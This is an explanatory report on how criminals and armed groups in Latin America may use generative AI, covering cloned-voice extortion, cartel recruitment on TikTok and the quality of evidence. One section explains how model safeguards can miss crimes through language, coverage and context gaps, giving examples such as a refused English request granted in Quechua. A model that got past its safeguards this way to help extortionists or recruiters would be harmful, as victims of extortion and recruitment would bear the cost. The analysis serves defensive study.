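# AI misuse in countries with armed groups and large illicit economies

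## Armed groups, illicit economies and what generative AI adds

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, video or speech on request. Criminals can use it for office tasks such as drafting messages, translating and sorting lists of names, and to imitate people on the telephone. In parts of Latin America and Southeast Asia, they would be doing so where armed groups control territory and much of the trade is illegal. This raises the questions of what criminals there do with AI and whether safeguards that developers wrote with English-language crimes in mind would catch it.

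A non-state armed group is an organisation outside the state that uses weapons to control people, territory or trade. Drug cartels, militias, guerrilla forces and prison gangs are examples. An illicit economy is the production and trade of illegal goods and services, along with the people and legal firms that depend on it, such as farmers who grow coca and refiners who buy gold without asking where it came from.

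The legal definition of an organised criminal group is wider. *Research Brief on Transnational Organized Crime* (2026), from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC), uses the definition in a UN convention of 2000, which is three or more people who act together over a period of time to commit serious crimes for material gain. The group doesn't need to have guns or control territory. The definition therefore covers three card fraudsters working together as well as the Primeiro Comando da Capital, a Brazilian prison gang with 30,000 to 40,000 members, according to the Igarapé Institute (2026), a Brazilian think tank. Because the definition is so broad, UNODC distinguishes between groups oriented towards trade, which move goods, keep a low profile and have little need for territory, and groups oriented towards governance, which cultivate a reputation for violence to help them control a place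 or a market.

Armed groups with political aims can also take part in illicit business. The Ejército de Liberación Nacional (ELN), a Colombian guerrilla force, produces and traffics cocaine. Militias in the Mekong region protect scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, run online fraud. The distinction between political and criminal groups has blurred further since the United States began listing cartels as terrorist organisations in 2025.

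### How territory turns into income

Drugs remain the financial base of most large trafficking groups. Cocaine production reached a record 3,708 tonnes in 2023, according to the Igarapé Institute, and a group that holds the right valley or river port can grow coca, process it into cocaine or charge others for letting the drug through. *Criminality and Multi-Crime Dynamics* (Aponte and Cote, 2025), a study for the research network Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, ranks illegal gold as the region's second-largest illicit economy after coca. Gold prices are high, and because most small-scale mining is informal, a group can take over a mine with little paperwork. It can also use the gold to launder cocaine money. Groups also profit from migration. In the Darién Gap, the jungle between Colombia and Panama, the Ejército Gaitanista de Colombia taxes the smugglers who bring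 migrants through.

Armed groups also use threats to collect regular protection payments from businesses and residents. Mexicans call this *cobro de piso* (roughly "floor charge"), and Ecuadorians call it the *vacuna* ("vaccine"). The income is steady and less vulnerable than a drug shipment to a single loss. A group can also disguise the payment by making a shopkeeper buy its goods or hire its labour at slightly above the market price. The Igarapé Institute describes payments that now cover whole sectors: shops, construction, transport and fishing in Ecuador, and avocados and limes in the Mexican state of Michoacán. Ecuadorian operators who refused to pay have suffered arson, kidnapping and murder. Aponte and Cote estimate that more than two million people in Rio de Janeiro live under militias. Most of the militiamen are off-duty or retired police officers, and residents and businesses pay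 them weekly.

Fraud doesn't require control of territory, although territory gives fraudsters a safe place to operate. Some groups also run *gota a gota* ("drop by drop") lending, which consists of illegal short-term loans at ruinous interest.

These trades differ in how much they depend on communication. Moving cocaine takes boats, chemists and bribed dock workers, while extortion and fraud consist largely of calls, messages, lists of targets and stories that a victim has to believe. If language models help armed groups at all, the effect should appear first in extortion and fraud.

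### The scale of it

Estimates of how many people live alongside such groups depend on what surveys ask. The Igarapé Institute estimates about 80 million in Latin America, based on surveys in which roughly 14% of respondents across 18 countries said that local criminal groups keep order or reduce crime. This probably undercounts the people affected, because those who see only the violence would not give that answer. UNODC reports that in 2020 surveys, also covering 18 countries, one respondent in three knew of criminal or armed groups where they lived, and about a third said that such groups practised extortion in their neighbourhood.

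Among homicides where the circumstances are known, organised crime accounts for half in the Americas and 22% worldwide. Ecuador's homicide rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 2018 to almost 51 in 2025, while other countries in the region grew safer over the same years.

The money involved is harder to measure. The Igarapé Institute cites a common estimate that criminal revenues in the Americas exceed $120 billion a year, of which the authorities seize less than 1%. *Crimen organizado se diversifica e infiltra cada vez más la economía legal* (2026), a UN news text reprinted by the Colombian station Radio Santa Fe, gives a UN estimate that crime of all kinds cost Latin America about $192 billion in 2022, or 3.44% of the region's output. For extortion in Mexico alone, Aponte and Cote give a figure of 226 billion pesos a year, or 1.25% of the economy. That is higher than the national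 statistics office's estimate of 1.07% for all crime against households. The two figures may differ in year and in whether they include firms, but figures that disagree this much are useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

### Why victims stay silent

The same statistics office also surveys people about crimes they have suffered, which is the best available check on police records. INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025) sampled about 102,000 homes and estimated that 33.5 million crimes took place in Mexico in 2024. In 93.2% of them, the victim did not report the crime or no investigation followed the report. The share was 93.4% in 2025, according to a newspaper column on the newest edition (Piz, 2026, *ENVIPE*). For extortion, it was 97% in 2024, according to unomasuno's *Extorsión*. Companies report few crimes too, even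 though they have lawyers and insurers to prompt them. They reported 9.9% of the crimes they suffered in 2025, according to INEGI's business survey (Hernández, 2026, *Sin denuncia o una indagatoria, 92% de delitos contra la IP*).

COPARMEX (2026), the Mexican employers' confederation, attributes the silence to fear, distrust of the authorities and a belief that a report will change nothing. That belief is reasonable, since only about one crime in 100 in 2025 ended well for the victim, according to Vanguardia's *Solo uno de cada 100 delitos en México tuvo una resolución positiva* (2026). The fear is reasonable too, because whoever collects the protection payments knows where the shop is and when it closes. Extortion networks in Mexico often work with corrupt police, as Aponte and Cote point out, so a complaint may reach officers involved in the extortion.

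Official trends are therefore nearly impossible to interpret. Recorded extortion in Mexico rose 9.17% in the first half of 2026, to 6,562 victims, the highest in 11 years according to El Imparcial's *Extorsión en México alcanza su nivel más alto en 11 años* (2026). INEGI's survey implies about 5.7 million extortions in 2024. The two sources count differently, but so little extortion is recorded that a modest change in willingness to report it could produce the whole increase. By contrast, the business survey found that the extortion rate fell in 2025, although extortion was still the crime that hit firms most, according to Morelos (2026) in *Extorsión, el delito que más golpea a las empresas en México*.

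In Guatemala, complaints of extortion fell 38% in the first eight months of 2026, according to La Hora's *La extorsión es más que miedo* (2026). Yet Prensa Libre's *Cae la victimización en Guatemala, pero crecen la extorsión y la desconfianza* (2026) covers a study that found both extortion and distrust of reporting it on the rise. La Hora also reports that extortionists demanded 97.7 million quetzales over those months and are known to have collected 5.7 million, about 6%. The true share must be higher, because people who pay quietly are the least likely to be counted. Still, many demands seem to fail, so an AI tool that made threats more convincing could help more of them succeed.

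### What the software does

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers requests by generating text piece by piece. It can write a letter in a chosen tone, translate, summarise a stack of documents or write computer code, and recent models can carry out long tasks with little supervision. An image generator is trained on pictures and their captions. The most common kind starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture matching the description is left. Related systems make video. Voice cloning software extracts what is distinctive about a person's voice from recordings, such as its pitch and accent, and can then read out any sentence in that voice. Some systems need only a few seconds of audio, about as much as a voicemail greeting provides.

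A newly trained language model will answer a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so developers add safety training, which teaches it to refuse or redirect harmful requests. People or other models write and grade example answers, and the developer adjusts the model until it favours the answers with good grades. The developer then tests the model by red teaming, which means deliberately asking it for harmful help. Developers choose both the training examples and the red-team attacks using a threat model, a working list of who might misuse the system, how, and against whom. If the list omits people who collect *cobro de piso*, the model may still refuse to help them, but only because their requests happen to resemble others it was trained to refuse.

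Companies that run models on their own servers can also use account-level detection, which finds misuse from the pattern of a user's activity over time instead of from a single request. This does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Users can also remove much of these models' safety training.

### Why the same tool might do more harm

The hypothesis is that a cloned voice demanding money does more damage in Guayaquil than the same audio would in Toronto, because of the victim's circumstances.

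A threat works if the victim believes it. Where armed groups operate nearby, a caller who claims to speak for one needs little proof and need not belong to it. Governance-oriented groups spend years building a reputation for violence, which an impostor with good voice software could exploit. The caller also runs less risk. The Igarapé Institute notes that police in many countries of the region solve fewer than 10% of homicides, so they are unlikely to trace a synthetic voice. Aponte and Cote write that gangs in Haiti often outgun the police. Where personal records leak widely, a caller can also learn the name of a daughter's school or the plate number of the family car, and a language model can turn a stolen database into a list of people worth calling. This use of stolen data is the least certain part of the argument, and the theft of Mexican government records is the most directly relevant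 case.

There are decent reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A group that can send two men to a shop to threaten its owner has little use for a synthetic voice. Labour is cheap, and Aponte and Cote describe Mexican extortion networks that already employ local people who know which targets are vulnerable, which is better information than most databases hold. Richer victims live elsewhere, so the most capable users of AI may target people abroad and leave local extortion to armed men. A case would support the hypothesis if AI supplied something the criminals lacked, such as a foreign language, a trusted voice or a competent programmer, and if weak policing or a nearby armed group made the result worse. A case in which AI only saved time would be much weaker evidence.

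### Three ways a safeguard can miss a crime

A language gap occurs when a model refuses a request in English but grants the same request in another language. For example, a model might decline when a user asks in English for an anonymous note to frighten a neighbour into moving a parked car, but write the note when asked in Quechua. The developer has already decided that the behaviour is harmful, so the remedy is more training and testing in the languages people speak.

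A coverage gap occurs when a crime is missing from the categories that developers use in policies, training data or tests, so the model may not recognise it in any language. For example, someone might ask for help tidying a table of shops, street blocks and weekly *vacuna* sums. *Vacuna* means "vaccine" but is also slang for an extortion payment, and a model without examples of the practice might mistake the table for a vaccination budget. Replacing the word with "security contribution" in plain English would not help, because no example connected such a table with extortion. Closing the gap requires someone who knows about the crime to add it to the categories.

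In a context gap, a request looks harmless by itself and only the surrounding facts make it harmful. For example, a user might ask for a job advertisement for ranch guards, with meals and lodging included. An honest rancher and a recruiter for an armed group would send the same words, so no amount of safety training can teach a model to tell them apart from the text. Refusing both would deny help to the rancher too. The recruiter could be caught only through account-level detection or by someone outside the AI company who knows that the ranch does not exist.

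A company that translates its English test questions into Spanish will find language gaps but still miss the other two kinds, because the translated questions cover the same crimes as the originals.

### Grading the evidence

Claims that criminals use AI can be sorted into four grades by the quality of their evidence. Direct evidence means account logs, seized devices, court filings or recordings that show AI in use. An official statement is weaker because a police force or ministry says that AI played a part but publishes nothing an outsider could check. Expert assessment is informed judgement from researchers or companies that is not based on an identifiable incident. Press repetition is the weakest, and articles that all trace back to one remark count as a single source.

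The Igarapé Institute, citing the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, writes that Brazilian criminal organisations have adopted AI voice synthesis and deepfake video for financial fraud. It names no case, so this is a plausible expert assessment that cannot be checked as it stands. News coverage can also overstate the role of AI. Radio Santa Fe ran a headline saying that organised crime was diversifying and entering the legal economy thanks to artificial intelligence. In the article, UN researchers say that AI and hired-out cybercrime services lower the barriers to crime. They say separately that cartels have used drug profits, business contacts and corrupt officials to move into mining and farming. The article does not connect the cartels' diversification to AI.

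Direct evidence will also be scarcest where the hypothesis predicts the most harm. If 97% of extortions are never investigated, few recordings reach a laboratory, and a frightened person on the telephone cannot tell a cloned voice from a good mimic. Researchers can therefore infer little from the few court cases about whether criminals use AI rarely or often. AI companies' logs are unusually valuable here because they do not depend on a victim coming forward, but they cover only the criminals who used those companies' own services.

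## Extortion with cloned voices: the arrests in Mexico in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, Mexico's security ministry and the prosecutor's office of the State of Mexico announced that they had broken up an extortion ring that used AI to imitate the voices of senior officials. Police had arrested five people in Metepec, next to the state capital, Toluca. The alleged leader was treasurer of the state of Michoacán in 2012 and 2013. The others are his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard. On 6 October a judge opened criminal proceedings against all five for extortion and ordered them held in prison while the case continues. The authorities' account of the scheme remains an allegation. The five are legally presumed innocent unless a court convicts them, as Update Me's *Detienen a familia que usaba IA para suplantar funcionarios y extorsionar* (2026) notes.

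### What the authorities allege

Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) gives the fullest version of that account. Someone claiming to be a senior official's private secretary first contacted the victim to win trust and collect personal details. The victim then heard from the supposed official, who might be a Supreme Court justice, a governor, a mayor or a member of the president's staff. This person asked for a job for somebody, a contract for services, or money, either for political operations or to speed up a payment. The group backed up the story with photographs and official logos. Prosecutors say it also used AI to imitate officials' voices and to invent conversations between them, which it sent to victims as text or voice messages.

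The targets were politicians, public servants and businesspeople. Investigators documented one attempt in which the group allegedly offered a contract to a company that makes technology for secure identity documents, in return for a large sum in cash. That is closer to fraud than to extortion, since the company would have paid for the prospect of gain rather than out of fear. But the group threatened people in some cases, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026).

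The group mostly asked for cash, because Mexican banks had flagged the former treasurer over earlier criminal activity. He had already been prosecuted for embezzlement, and Na’a (2026) recalls in *De exsecretario de finanzas de Fausto Vallejo a líder de red* that the press reported his arrest on that charge in 2017. Payments that had to go through a bank allegedly went to his daughter's architecture and construction firm. Investigators believe the family spent part of the proceeds on expensive property and cars.

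Some English-language coverage misidentified the victims. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that the former treasurer extorted judges, governors and presidential staff using clones of their own voices. In the Mexican accounts, the group impersonated these people rather than extorting them.

### When AI entered the scheme

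Officials date the scheme to at least 2021. Eje Central's *Se hacían pasar por ministros y gobernadores con ayuda de IA* (2026) reports that they listed its methods as social engineering (manipulating people into trusting a stranger), impersonation, telephone calls, WhatsApp messages and, last, AI. The announcement, as the Mexican press relayed it, doesn't give a date for the first use of AI. Voice cloning existed in 2021, but cheap online services that could copy a voice in Spanish from a short sample only became common from about 2023, so the group probably used ordinary human voices for a year or more.

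If so, the AI did a job that a human mimic could have done, or that needed no mimicry at all. Few people know what a governor's private secretary sounds like, so any confident caller could have handled the first contact. A clone would help more when the victim has heard the official on television or in meetings, and it would let a small family pose as many different officials. The authorities have published nothing that shows whether the group made more money once it had the software.

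The accounts also differ on how victims heard the artificial voices. Aristegui Noticias reports that the group used AI tools in telephone calls, while Diario Amanecer and Update Me report that it used them to fabricate conversations, which it then passed on to victims. A live conversation is much harder for software to fake than a short recording. With a recording, the victim seems to be overhearing two officials who have already agreed on something, and a laboratory can later examine the file left on the victim's phone.

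So far, the claim that the group used AI rests on an official statement, not direct evidence, and the news stories all draw on the same announcement. Prosecutors say that the group used at least 19 mobile phones, and they have matched some of the phones and SIM cards to numbers connected with victims. This is good evidence that the suspects made the calls, but it doesn't show that any voice was synthetic. Neither Diario Amanecer nor Update Me names a voice product or mentions a recording or a forensic test. The trial may not settle the question, because the charge is extortion, which prosecutors could prove from the threats, the phones and the payments without showing how anyone produced the voices.

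### Insiders, not a cartel

None of the Mexican accounts describes the suspects as members of a cartel or any other armed group. Their main asset seems to have been the former treasurer's career in government. According to Diario Amanecer, he used contacts from that career to get the telephone numbers of politicians, officials and businesspeople. He also knew at first hand how the administrations of Michoacán, other states and the federal government were organised, according to the arrest report quoted by Aristegui Noticias. An armed group that wanted to copy the scheme could clone the same voices, because justices and governors often speak in public. It would have to get the numbers and inside knowledge elsewhere, for example from a corrupt official or stolen government records.

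The case therefore shows a method that armed groups could use, but it is not an example of one using it. It also fits only half of the hypothesis that AI does more harm where such groups are strong. AI allegedly gave the criminals a trusted voice, which they lacked, but the victims had no gunmen to fear. The scheme worked, if it worked as described, because the victims found it believable that a governor or a justice would ask for cash or a job for a friend, and because a public servant has reasons not to refuse such a person. This expectation of corruption made the voice dangerous, and it could make the same trick work in places with no armed groups.

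### Ordinary telephone extortion

Most telephone extortion in Mexico is less selective. In the spring of 2026, police in the State of Mexico closed 67 call centres that they said criminals were using for extortion and fraud. They also seized five loan companies, 14 drug sales points and 106 businesses that served as fronts, according to Mexico Daily Post's *Edomex disconnects extortion call centers; 102 arrested* (2026). Investigators said the sites stored databases and coordinated calls to large numbers of people. Mexico News Daily's *102 arrested, 67 properties seized in bust of fraud network* reports that 77 of the 102 people arrested were foreigners, and that the 50 whom prosecutors had charged included 22 Mexicans and 20 Colombians. An operation like this relies on volume, so it can succeed even if it fails with nearly everyone it calls.

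The state's security ministry dealt with 2,523 reports between 1 and 25 December 2025, of which 1,076 concerned telephone extortion and 749 telephone fraud, according to a press release (Secretaría de Seguridad del Estado de México, 2025). In 899 cases the caller claimed to have investigated the victim and threatened to harm them. In another 235 the caller posed as a relative or acquaintance. Only 36 reports concerned protection payments, but this count is a poor measure of how common those are, since their victims have the most to fear from reporting.

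The ministry also says its advice prevented 84% of the payments extortionists demanded, worth about 27.5 million pesos. The share among all victims is surely lower, because people who call for advice before paying are the easiest to protect. Still, the figure suggests that many of these threats fail once the victim talks to someone else.

In a faked kidnapping, a caller tells a family that he is holding one of its members, who is in fact safe, and demands a ransom before the family can find out. Traditionally an accomplice cries or calls for help in the background, and the frightened relatives mistake the voice for that of their family member. Particle.news' *Security Forces Dismantle Virtual Kidnapping Extortion Ring in Central Mexico* summarises the arrest of four people in Puebla and Mexico City who allegedly staged such kidnappings from a makeshift telephone booth while posing as a cartel.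 Two of them already had warrants for aggravated kidnapping. This case is closer to the hypothesis than the Metepec case, because the callers exploited an armed group's reputation. But the summary doesn't mention AI, and the method doesn't require it. A cloned voice could replace the accomplice and might convince a parent who would have doubted a stranger's sobbing.

### What the statistics show

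Official counts of extortion differ so much that it is hard to see any effect of new technology in them. Mexico Daily Post reports that people in the State of Mexico filed 1,084 extortion complaints between July 2025 and the end of March 2026, and that 62% of these concerned remote extortion. That is about four complaints a day. Over 25 days in December, the state security ministry received about 43 reports a day of telephone extortion alone. Presumably most people who ask the ministry for help never file a formal complaint. The reports from those 25 days equal about a sixth of all the extortion victims that authorities recorded nationwide in the first half of 2026.

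The 9% national rise over those months is also hard to interpret because, according to COPARMEX, states are starting to count attempted extortion under a new recording rule. Attempts made up 14.5% of the national total in the first quarter. If that share held for the whole half-year and no state had counted attempts before, excluding them would turn the rise into a fall of about 7%. Some states probably did count attempts earlier, so the true effect is smaller, but the new rule may still account for much of the increase.

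Surveys avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on victims filing complaints. COPARMEX surveyed 3,850 business owners and found that 17.3% of firms had suffered at least one extortion, according to El Cronista's *Auxilio, la extorsión tiene de rodillas a las empresas*. Of those firms, 68.8% had received the demand by telephone, so the telephone is already the usual way to extort a Mexican business, with or without AI.

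unomasuno's *México tiene gran actividad criminal* (2026) reports that, in the household survey, robbery has fallen from 52% to 32% of all crimes since 2018, while the rate of fraud has risen by 63%, threats by 54% and extortion by 33%. These figures are not enough to attribute the shift from robbery to crimes that a person can commit from a distance to AI, because the comparison starts about five years before cheap voice cloning, and smartphones, instant bank transfers and leaked databases all spread over the same period.

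### Why nobody knows how many voices are cloned

None of these counts records how often callers used a cloned voice. The state ministry's list, for instance, has an entry for people who pose as a relative but none for an artificial voice. The number of confirmed cases is therefore unknown, and the Metepec case can't be counted as confirmed yet because the announcement is an allegation.

Better forms would help only a little, because victims can't reliably tell whether a voice was cloned. Faked kidnappings worked before voice cloning existed, and parents believed they had heard their own child. A mother's report today that the voice sounded exactly like her son fits a clone and a human accomplice about equally well. Victims who have just read about the Metepec arrests may suspect AI in any convincing call, and those who have never heard of voice cloning won't suspect it even when the voice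 is artificial. Few people record a call that frightens them, and telephone lines cut out part of the sound that an examiner would want to analyse.

The way authorities handle complaints makes this worse. The Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano, a Mexican civic group that monitors crime, collected accounts from victims who had sought help. They often got no response, or only leaflets and telephone numbers. Some filed a formal complaint but had no way to follow it up, and in the worst cases officials extorted them too. The group wants authorities to classify extortion by its context and by who commits it, not only by whether the first contact came by telephone, in person or online. This would help to distinguish armed groups from impostors, but it wouldn't show whether a voice was real.

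Most of the fakes that Mexicans can confirm are public. Riviera Maya News' *Cybercriminals target Mexico with deepfake attacks using public figures* reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum has warned about AI-generated videos that clone her voice and image to sell sham government investments, for example in the state oil company Pemex. Fraudsters have also used the image of the Supreme Court's president, Hugo Aguilar. In these cases the video stays available for analysis and the person in it can deny having made it. After a private extortion call, there is usually no recording to analyze and no one who can deny being the speaker. Confirming that a voice was cloned would require a saved voice message, software on a seized device or the records of the company that generated the audio.

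### What the law covers

Mexico adopted a general law against extortion in November 2025. A month earlier, the Gaceta Parlamentaria (2025), the official gazette of the Chamber of Deputies, published a description of the crime that includes *cobro de piso*, intimidation by telephone or through technological means, and faked accidents. The description mentions the offenders' technological sophistication but not AI. It explains the problem rather than defining the offence, so it doesn't show whether the final law singles AI out.

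This may not matter much for the basic offence, because a threat made in a cloned voice is still a threat, and prosecutors in the Metepec case charged extortion. A specific mention of AI could justify a longer sentence, but prosecutors would then have to prove that the voice was artificial, which is the hardest part of the case to establish. Requiring police by law to preserve voice messages and search seized phones for voice software would probably reveal more about how common cloning is. The main weakness is that nobody investigates the great majority of extortions, and a law does little about those.

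### What families, banks and phone companies can check

The most useful advice is the same whether or not the voice is real. If a relative seems to be in danger, the Secretaría de Seguridad del Estado de México recommends staying calm, trying to find that person before paying anything, and telling the authorities. Calling the supposed victim's own number exposes a faked kidnapping whether the criminals use a sobbing accomplice or a perfect voice clone. Families can also agree on a word that only they know. Neither check is certain to work, because the relative may not answer and a parent may be too frightened to hang up and try.

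An office can apply the same principle by calling back on a number from its own directory. But a junior official who receives confidential orders that seem to come from a governor, as in the Metepec scheme, is unlikely to call the governor's office to ask whether they are genuine. The check would have to be a rule for everyone, so that making the call doesn't look like distrust.

Banks can delay a first payment to an unknown account and ask the customer about it, which gives the family time to find the missing person. In the Metepec case, banks had flagged the former treasurer, and the group allegedly tried to get around this by asking for cash and using a relative's architecture firm. A bank might still have noticed that the firm was receiving money from people with no building projects, but it could not have stopped the cash payments.

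Phone companies can act more easily against call centres, where one line may ring hundreds of strangers in a day, than against a group that contacts a few carefully chosen politicians. They can block numbers that many customers report and warn people about suspicious calls, but the smaller group would look much like any other customer.

### Safeguards in voice-cloning products

A chatbot's safety training doesn't protect against voice cloning, so developers of voice products have to build separate controls.

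The most direct control is a consent check, in which the service tries to establish that the person whose voice it copies has agreed. In stricter versions, that person must read out a particular sentence, which the service compares with the sample. In the weakest, the user only has to tick a box saying that permission exists, which won't stop someone planning extortion. Some companies also block the voices of well-known politicians, but a list compiled with American and British elections in mind may omit a Mexican governor or Supreme Court justice whose voice would be very useful to a fraudster in Mexico.

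Companies can also screen the text, which should catch explicit threats, at least in languages the filter handles well. Screening would miss a polite message saying that the justice will call this afternoon about a contract, because the filter lacks the context to recognize the message as harmful. A chatbot asked to draft the same message would lack that context too.

Some developers of voice-cloning tools add an inaudible watermark to the audio or keep records that link each recording to an account. These measures do little for the person who answers the call, but they could help an investigator with a saved message trace who made it. They work only if the criminal used a commercial service, because people can avoid such controls by downloading a voice model, just as they can with open-weight language models.

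## Recruitment by armed groups on social media

An armed group that fights rivals and the army needs thousands of members and has to keep replacing the ones it loses, whereas the Metepec ring, as prosecutors describe it, needed five people. *Del scroll al "jale"* (2026), a study from El Colegio de México, a research university in Mexico City, cites an estimate that Mexican cartels had between 160,000 and 185,000 members in 2022. Estimates of how many members are minors range from 30,000 to 75,000, and the higher figure dates from 2013.

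In March 2025 Guerreros Buscadores, a group searching for missing relatives, found hundreds of shoes and what appeared to be charred remains at Rancho Izaguirre in the state of Jalisco. Federal officials confirmed that the Cártel Jalisco Nueva Generación (CJNG), one of Mexico's strongest criminal organisations, had used the ranch to recruit and train people. The man they identified as head of the training had offered false jobs on social media, including work as a security guard, according to El Colegio de México's *A un año del hallazgo del Rancho Izaguirre* (2026).

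### A hundred accounts on TikTok

A month after the discovery, El Colegio de México's *Criminal recruitment on TikTok* (2025) documented about 100 accounts that recruited for criminal groups, promoted them or sold illegal services. The researchers first browsed TikTok for the words, songs, hashtags and emojis that recruitment posts had in common. They sorted the accounts by hand into six categories: recruitment, propaganda, border crossings, arms trafficking, presumed prostitution and invitations to suspicious businesses. Northeastern University in Boston, which had access to TikTok's data, then supplied figures such as the numbers of followers, likes and comments.

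Of the 100 accounts, 47 recruited openly and 31 spread propaganda without offering work. Six advertised crossings into the United States and three sold guns. These shares apply to the sample, not to TikTok as a whole, because several people collected the accounts using different criteria. Primicias' *Cartel Jalisco Nueva Generación y de Sinaloa, de México, usan TikTok* (2025) reports that 54% of the accounts had links to the CJNG. The cartel may well be the most active recruiter, but its accounts are also easier to find because it has the most recognisable symbols.

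A rooster emoji stands for Nemesio Oseguera, the CJNG's leader at the time, whose nickname was "lord of the roosters". The letters "ch" followed by a slice of pizza refer to a faction of the Sinaloa Cartel. Other posts used hashtags such as *#trabajoparalamaña*, roughly "work for the mob". Pay, training and lodging tended to appear together in the captions (correlations between 0.7 and 0.82), so recruiters seem to offer them as a package. A few accounts, often run by women, promised support to "single mothers and students".

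Accounts that used criminal slang had slightly fewer followers and likes. The correlations are weak (about −0.2), and the researchers advise caution with values that low. If the pattern is real, a recruiter could write like an ordinary employer without losing followers or likes, and moderators would find the post harder to spot. Some accounts in the sample already did this. They used no cartel symbols, promised easy money and asked viewers to send a private message.

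The researchers reported no AI-generated content, but their method was unlikely to detect any. They had analysed the captions but not yet the images or videos, and captions written by a chatbot look like those written by people.

### Viewers who ask for work

The follow-up study examined 100 videos that the team downloaded between March and August 2025. Three people browsed TikTok starting from the hashtag *#reclutamiento* ("recruitment"), partly without an account and partly with one whose recommendations already leaned towards violence. They recorded whether each video contained a direct offer, imagery celebrating criminal life, a wish to join, and music or other sound.

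Some videos offered nothing, but users still commented to ask how to get in or to offer their services. One such collage, with 1.7 million views, showed pickup trucks on a dirt road, a small plane and the drug lord Pablo Escobar as played in the series *Narcos*. Its text said that this was the only social circle the poster cared to join. El Colegio de México concludes that recruitment can start with the audience, but a comment asking for work may also be a joke or a boast, and the researchers did not check whether the commenters joined.

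Of the dated videos, 53 came from after the discovery of the ranch and 30 from before it. The researchers take this as a sign that recruiters adapted to public attention instead of retreating. But they started collecting ten days after the discovery, and TikTok tends to show recent videos, so newer videos would probably have outnumbered older ones anyway. The researchers again reported no AI-generated content. This time they had watched and described every video, so the result is somewhat more informative, but they had no test for synthetic images or speech.

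### What TikTok and the government removed

TikTok's rules forbid users to promote criminal organisations or recruit for them. Some accounts in the first study soon disappeared, because TikTok closed them or their owners deleted them. In March 2025, the Mexican government announced the closure of 39 recruitment accounts on TikTok and other platforms. By April it had counted 200 pages taken down, but recruiters opened new ones.

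TikTok's own figures suggest that its moderators often reach Mexican videos after people have already watched them. Of the violent and criminal content TikTok removed worldwide between July and September 2025, it took down 51.2% before anyone had watched it. In Mexico the share was 34.2%. The share removed within 24 hours was slightly higher in Mexico than the worldwide 76.9%, so moderators there seem to work about as fast as elsewhere, but people watch the videos sooner. These percentages exclude videos TikTok never removed, and they cover far more than cartel recruitment.

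The government had little law to rely on. Mexico has no separate offence of criminal recruitment, and in 2023 and 2024 TikTok restricted no content or accounts for breaking Mexican law. Legislators have since proposed making recruitment a crime, but most of their bills cover only minors taken by force. Those bills would not cover an adult who answers a false advertisement or a boy who asks for work in the comments.

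### What EL PACCTO 2.0 observed

The most detailed argument that AI is changing recruitment is in *Reclutados por el algoritmo* (Levesque, 2026), a study from EL PACCTO 2.0, an EU-funded programme against organised crime. The study draws on public sources, police and UN reports, journalism and interviews with experts. Its central claim, according to the programme's English summary, *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI*, is that AI leaves the logic of recruitment unchanged but lowers the barriers of cost, skill and language.

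Levesque reproduces a job advertisement from WhatsApp that he identifies as AI-generated. It is written in fluent English, has a professional layout, and offers free food, lodging and transport, but it charges applicants a "service fee", which can be a sign of labour exploitation. He also describes a trafficking network that used AI to analyse women's social media profiles and pick out the vulnerable ones. French and Spanish police targeted the network in a 2022 operation. Scam compounds also use AI-written job advertisements.

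None of these examples involves an armed group recruiting fighters. Levesque's claim about Mexican cartels is an expert assessment based on the first TikTok study, reports about coded language and job offers hidden in comment sections, and a 2026 Medium article about cartels' use of AI-generated content.

Other parts of the study are projections. Levesque describes recruitment without a human operator as emerging but credible, and says current systems still need a person to adjust the scripts and step in. He cites an experiment in which people chatted for a week with either a human or a language model without knowing which. When asked to complete a task, 46% of those who had talked to the model complied, compared with 18% of those who had talked to a human. This is good evidence that a model can win a stranger's trust. But joining a cartel is a far bigger step than completing a task for a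 chat partner, and the experiment doesn't show whether any recruiter has used a model this way. For the claim that one system could run hundreds of recruitment conversations at once, Levesque cites his own earlier article and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. There is little reason to doubt the capability, but these sources do not document criminals using it.

### Teenagers hired for violence

Levesque's best-documented cases of online recruitment come from Europe, where criminal networks hire strangers to commit single acts of violence, from intimidation to murder. The buyer pays per job instead of keeping gunmen on the payroll. Recruiters search social media, gaming sites and encrypted messaging apps, and they prefer minors, who face lighter punishment. Danish police arrested people as young as 14 over attempted murders ordered through encrypted platforms, with suspects in Sweden, Morocco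 and Denmark. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Child soldiers of Europe* describes a young Dutchman who carried out a shooting in Hamburg over a territorial dispute, although he apparently had no ties to the city's underworld.

In April 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, set up a task force against this trade. Good Morning America reported that by June 2026 the task force had made nearly 300 arrests and identified more than 1,500 people and 15,000 online accounts. These figures measure online hiring, and neither account includes the number of recruiters who used AI. An AI model could translate between a buyer in one country and a teenager in another, but many of the young people involved already speak English or share a language with the recruiter.

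European networks have to persuade recruits because they control no territory in which to force them. The CJNG and the ELN can do both, and Levesque notes that they also recruit under direct threat. They therefore need persuasive text less, but a false advertisement can do more harm when they use it. A teenager in Copenhagen who changes his mind can often stay at home, but someone who takes a bus to a ranch in Jalisco and finds armed men there can't leave, so the advertisement only has to convince him until he arrives.

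### Colombia and Ecuador

*Is Latin America Prepared to Mitigate Digital Recruitment by Crime Groups?* (Ardila, 2025), an article for the investigative outlet InSight Crime, describes a boom in the recruitment of children through social media and online games, and covers Colombia and Ecuador as well as Mexico. Criminal groups used to offer poor minors money to smuggle drugs or kill. They can now reach children through everyday apps and games, using methods such as fake jobs and extortion. The UN warned in April 2025 that armed groups in Colombia were using TikTok and Facebook to recruit minors, and EL PACCTO 2.0 lists gang recruitment in Ecuador among its documented cases.

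Armed groups also recruit adults. In June 2025 Mexican officials confirmed that the CJNG and the Sinaloa Cartel were recruiting former Colombian soldiers for their combat experience. Police had just arrested 12 Colombians in Michoacán in connection with a mine attack that killed eight Mexican soldiers. The recruiters and recruits both speak Spanish, so translation software would not help them.

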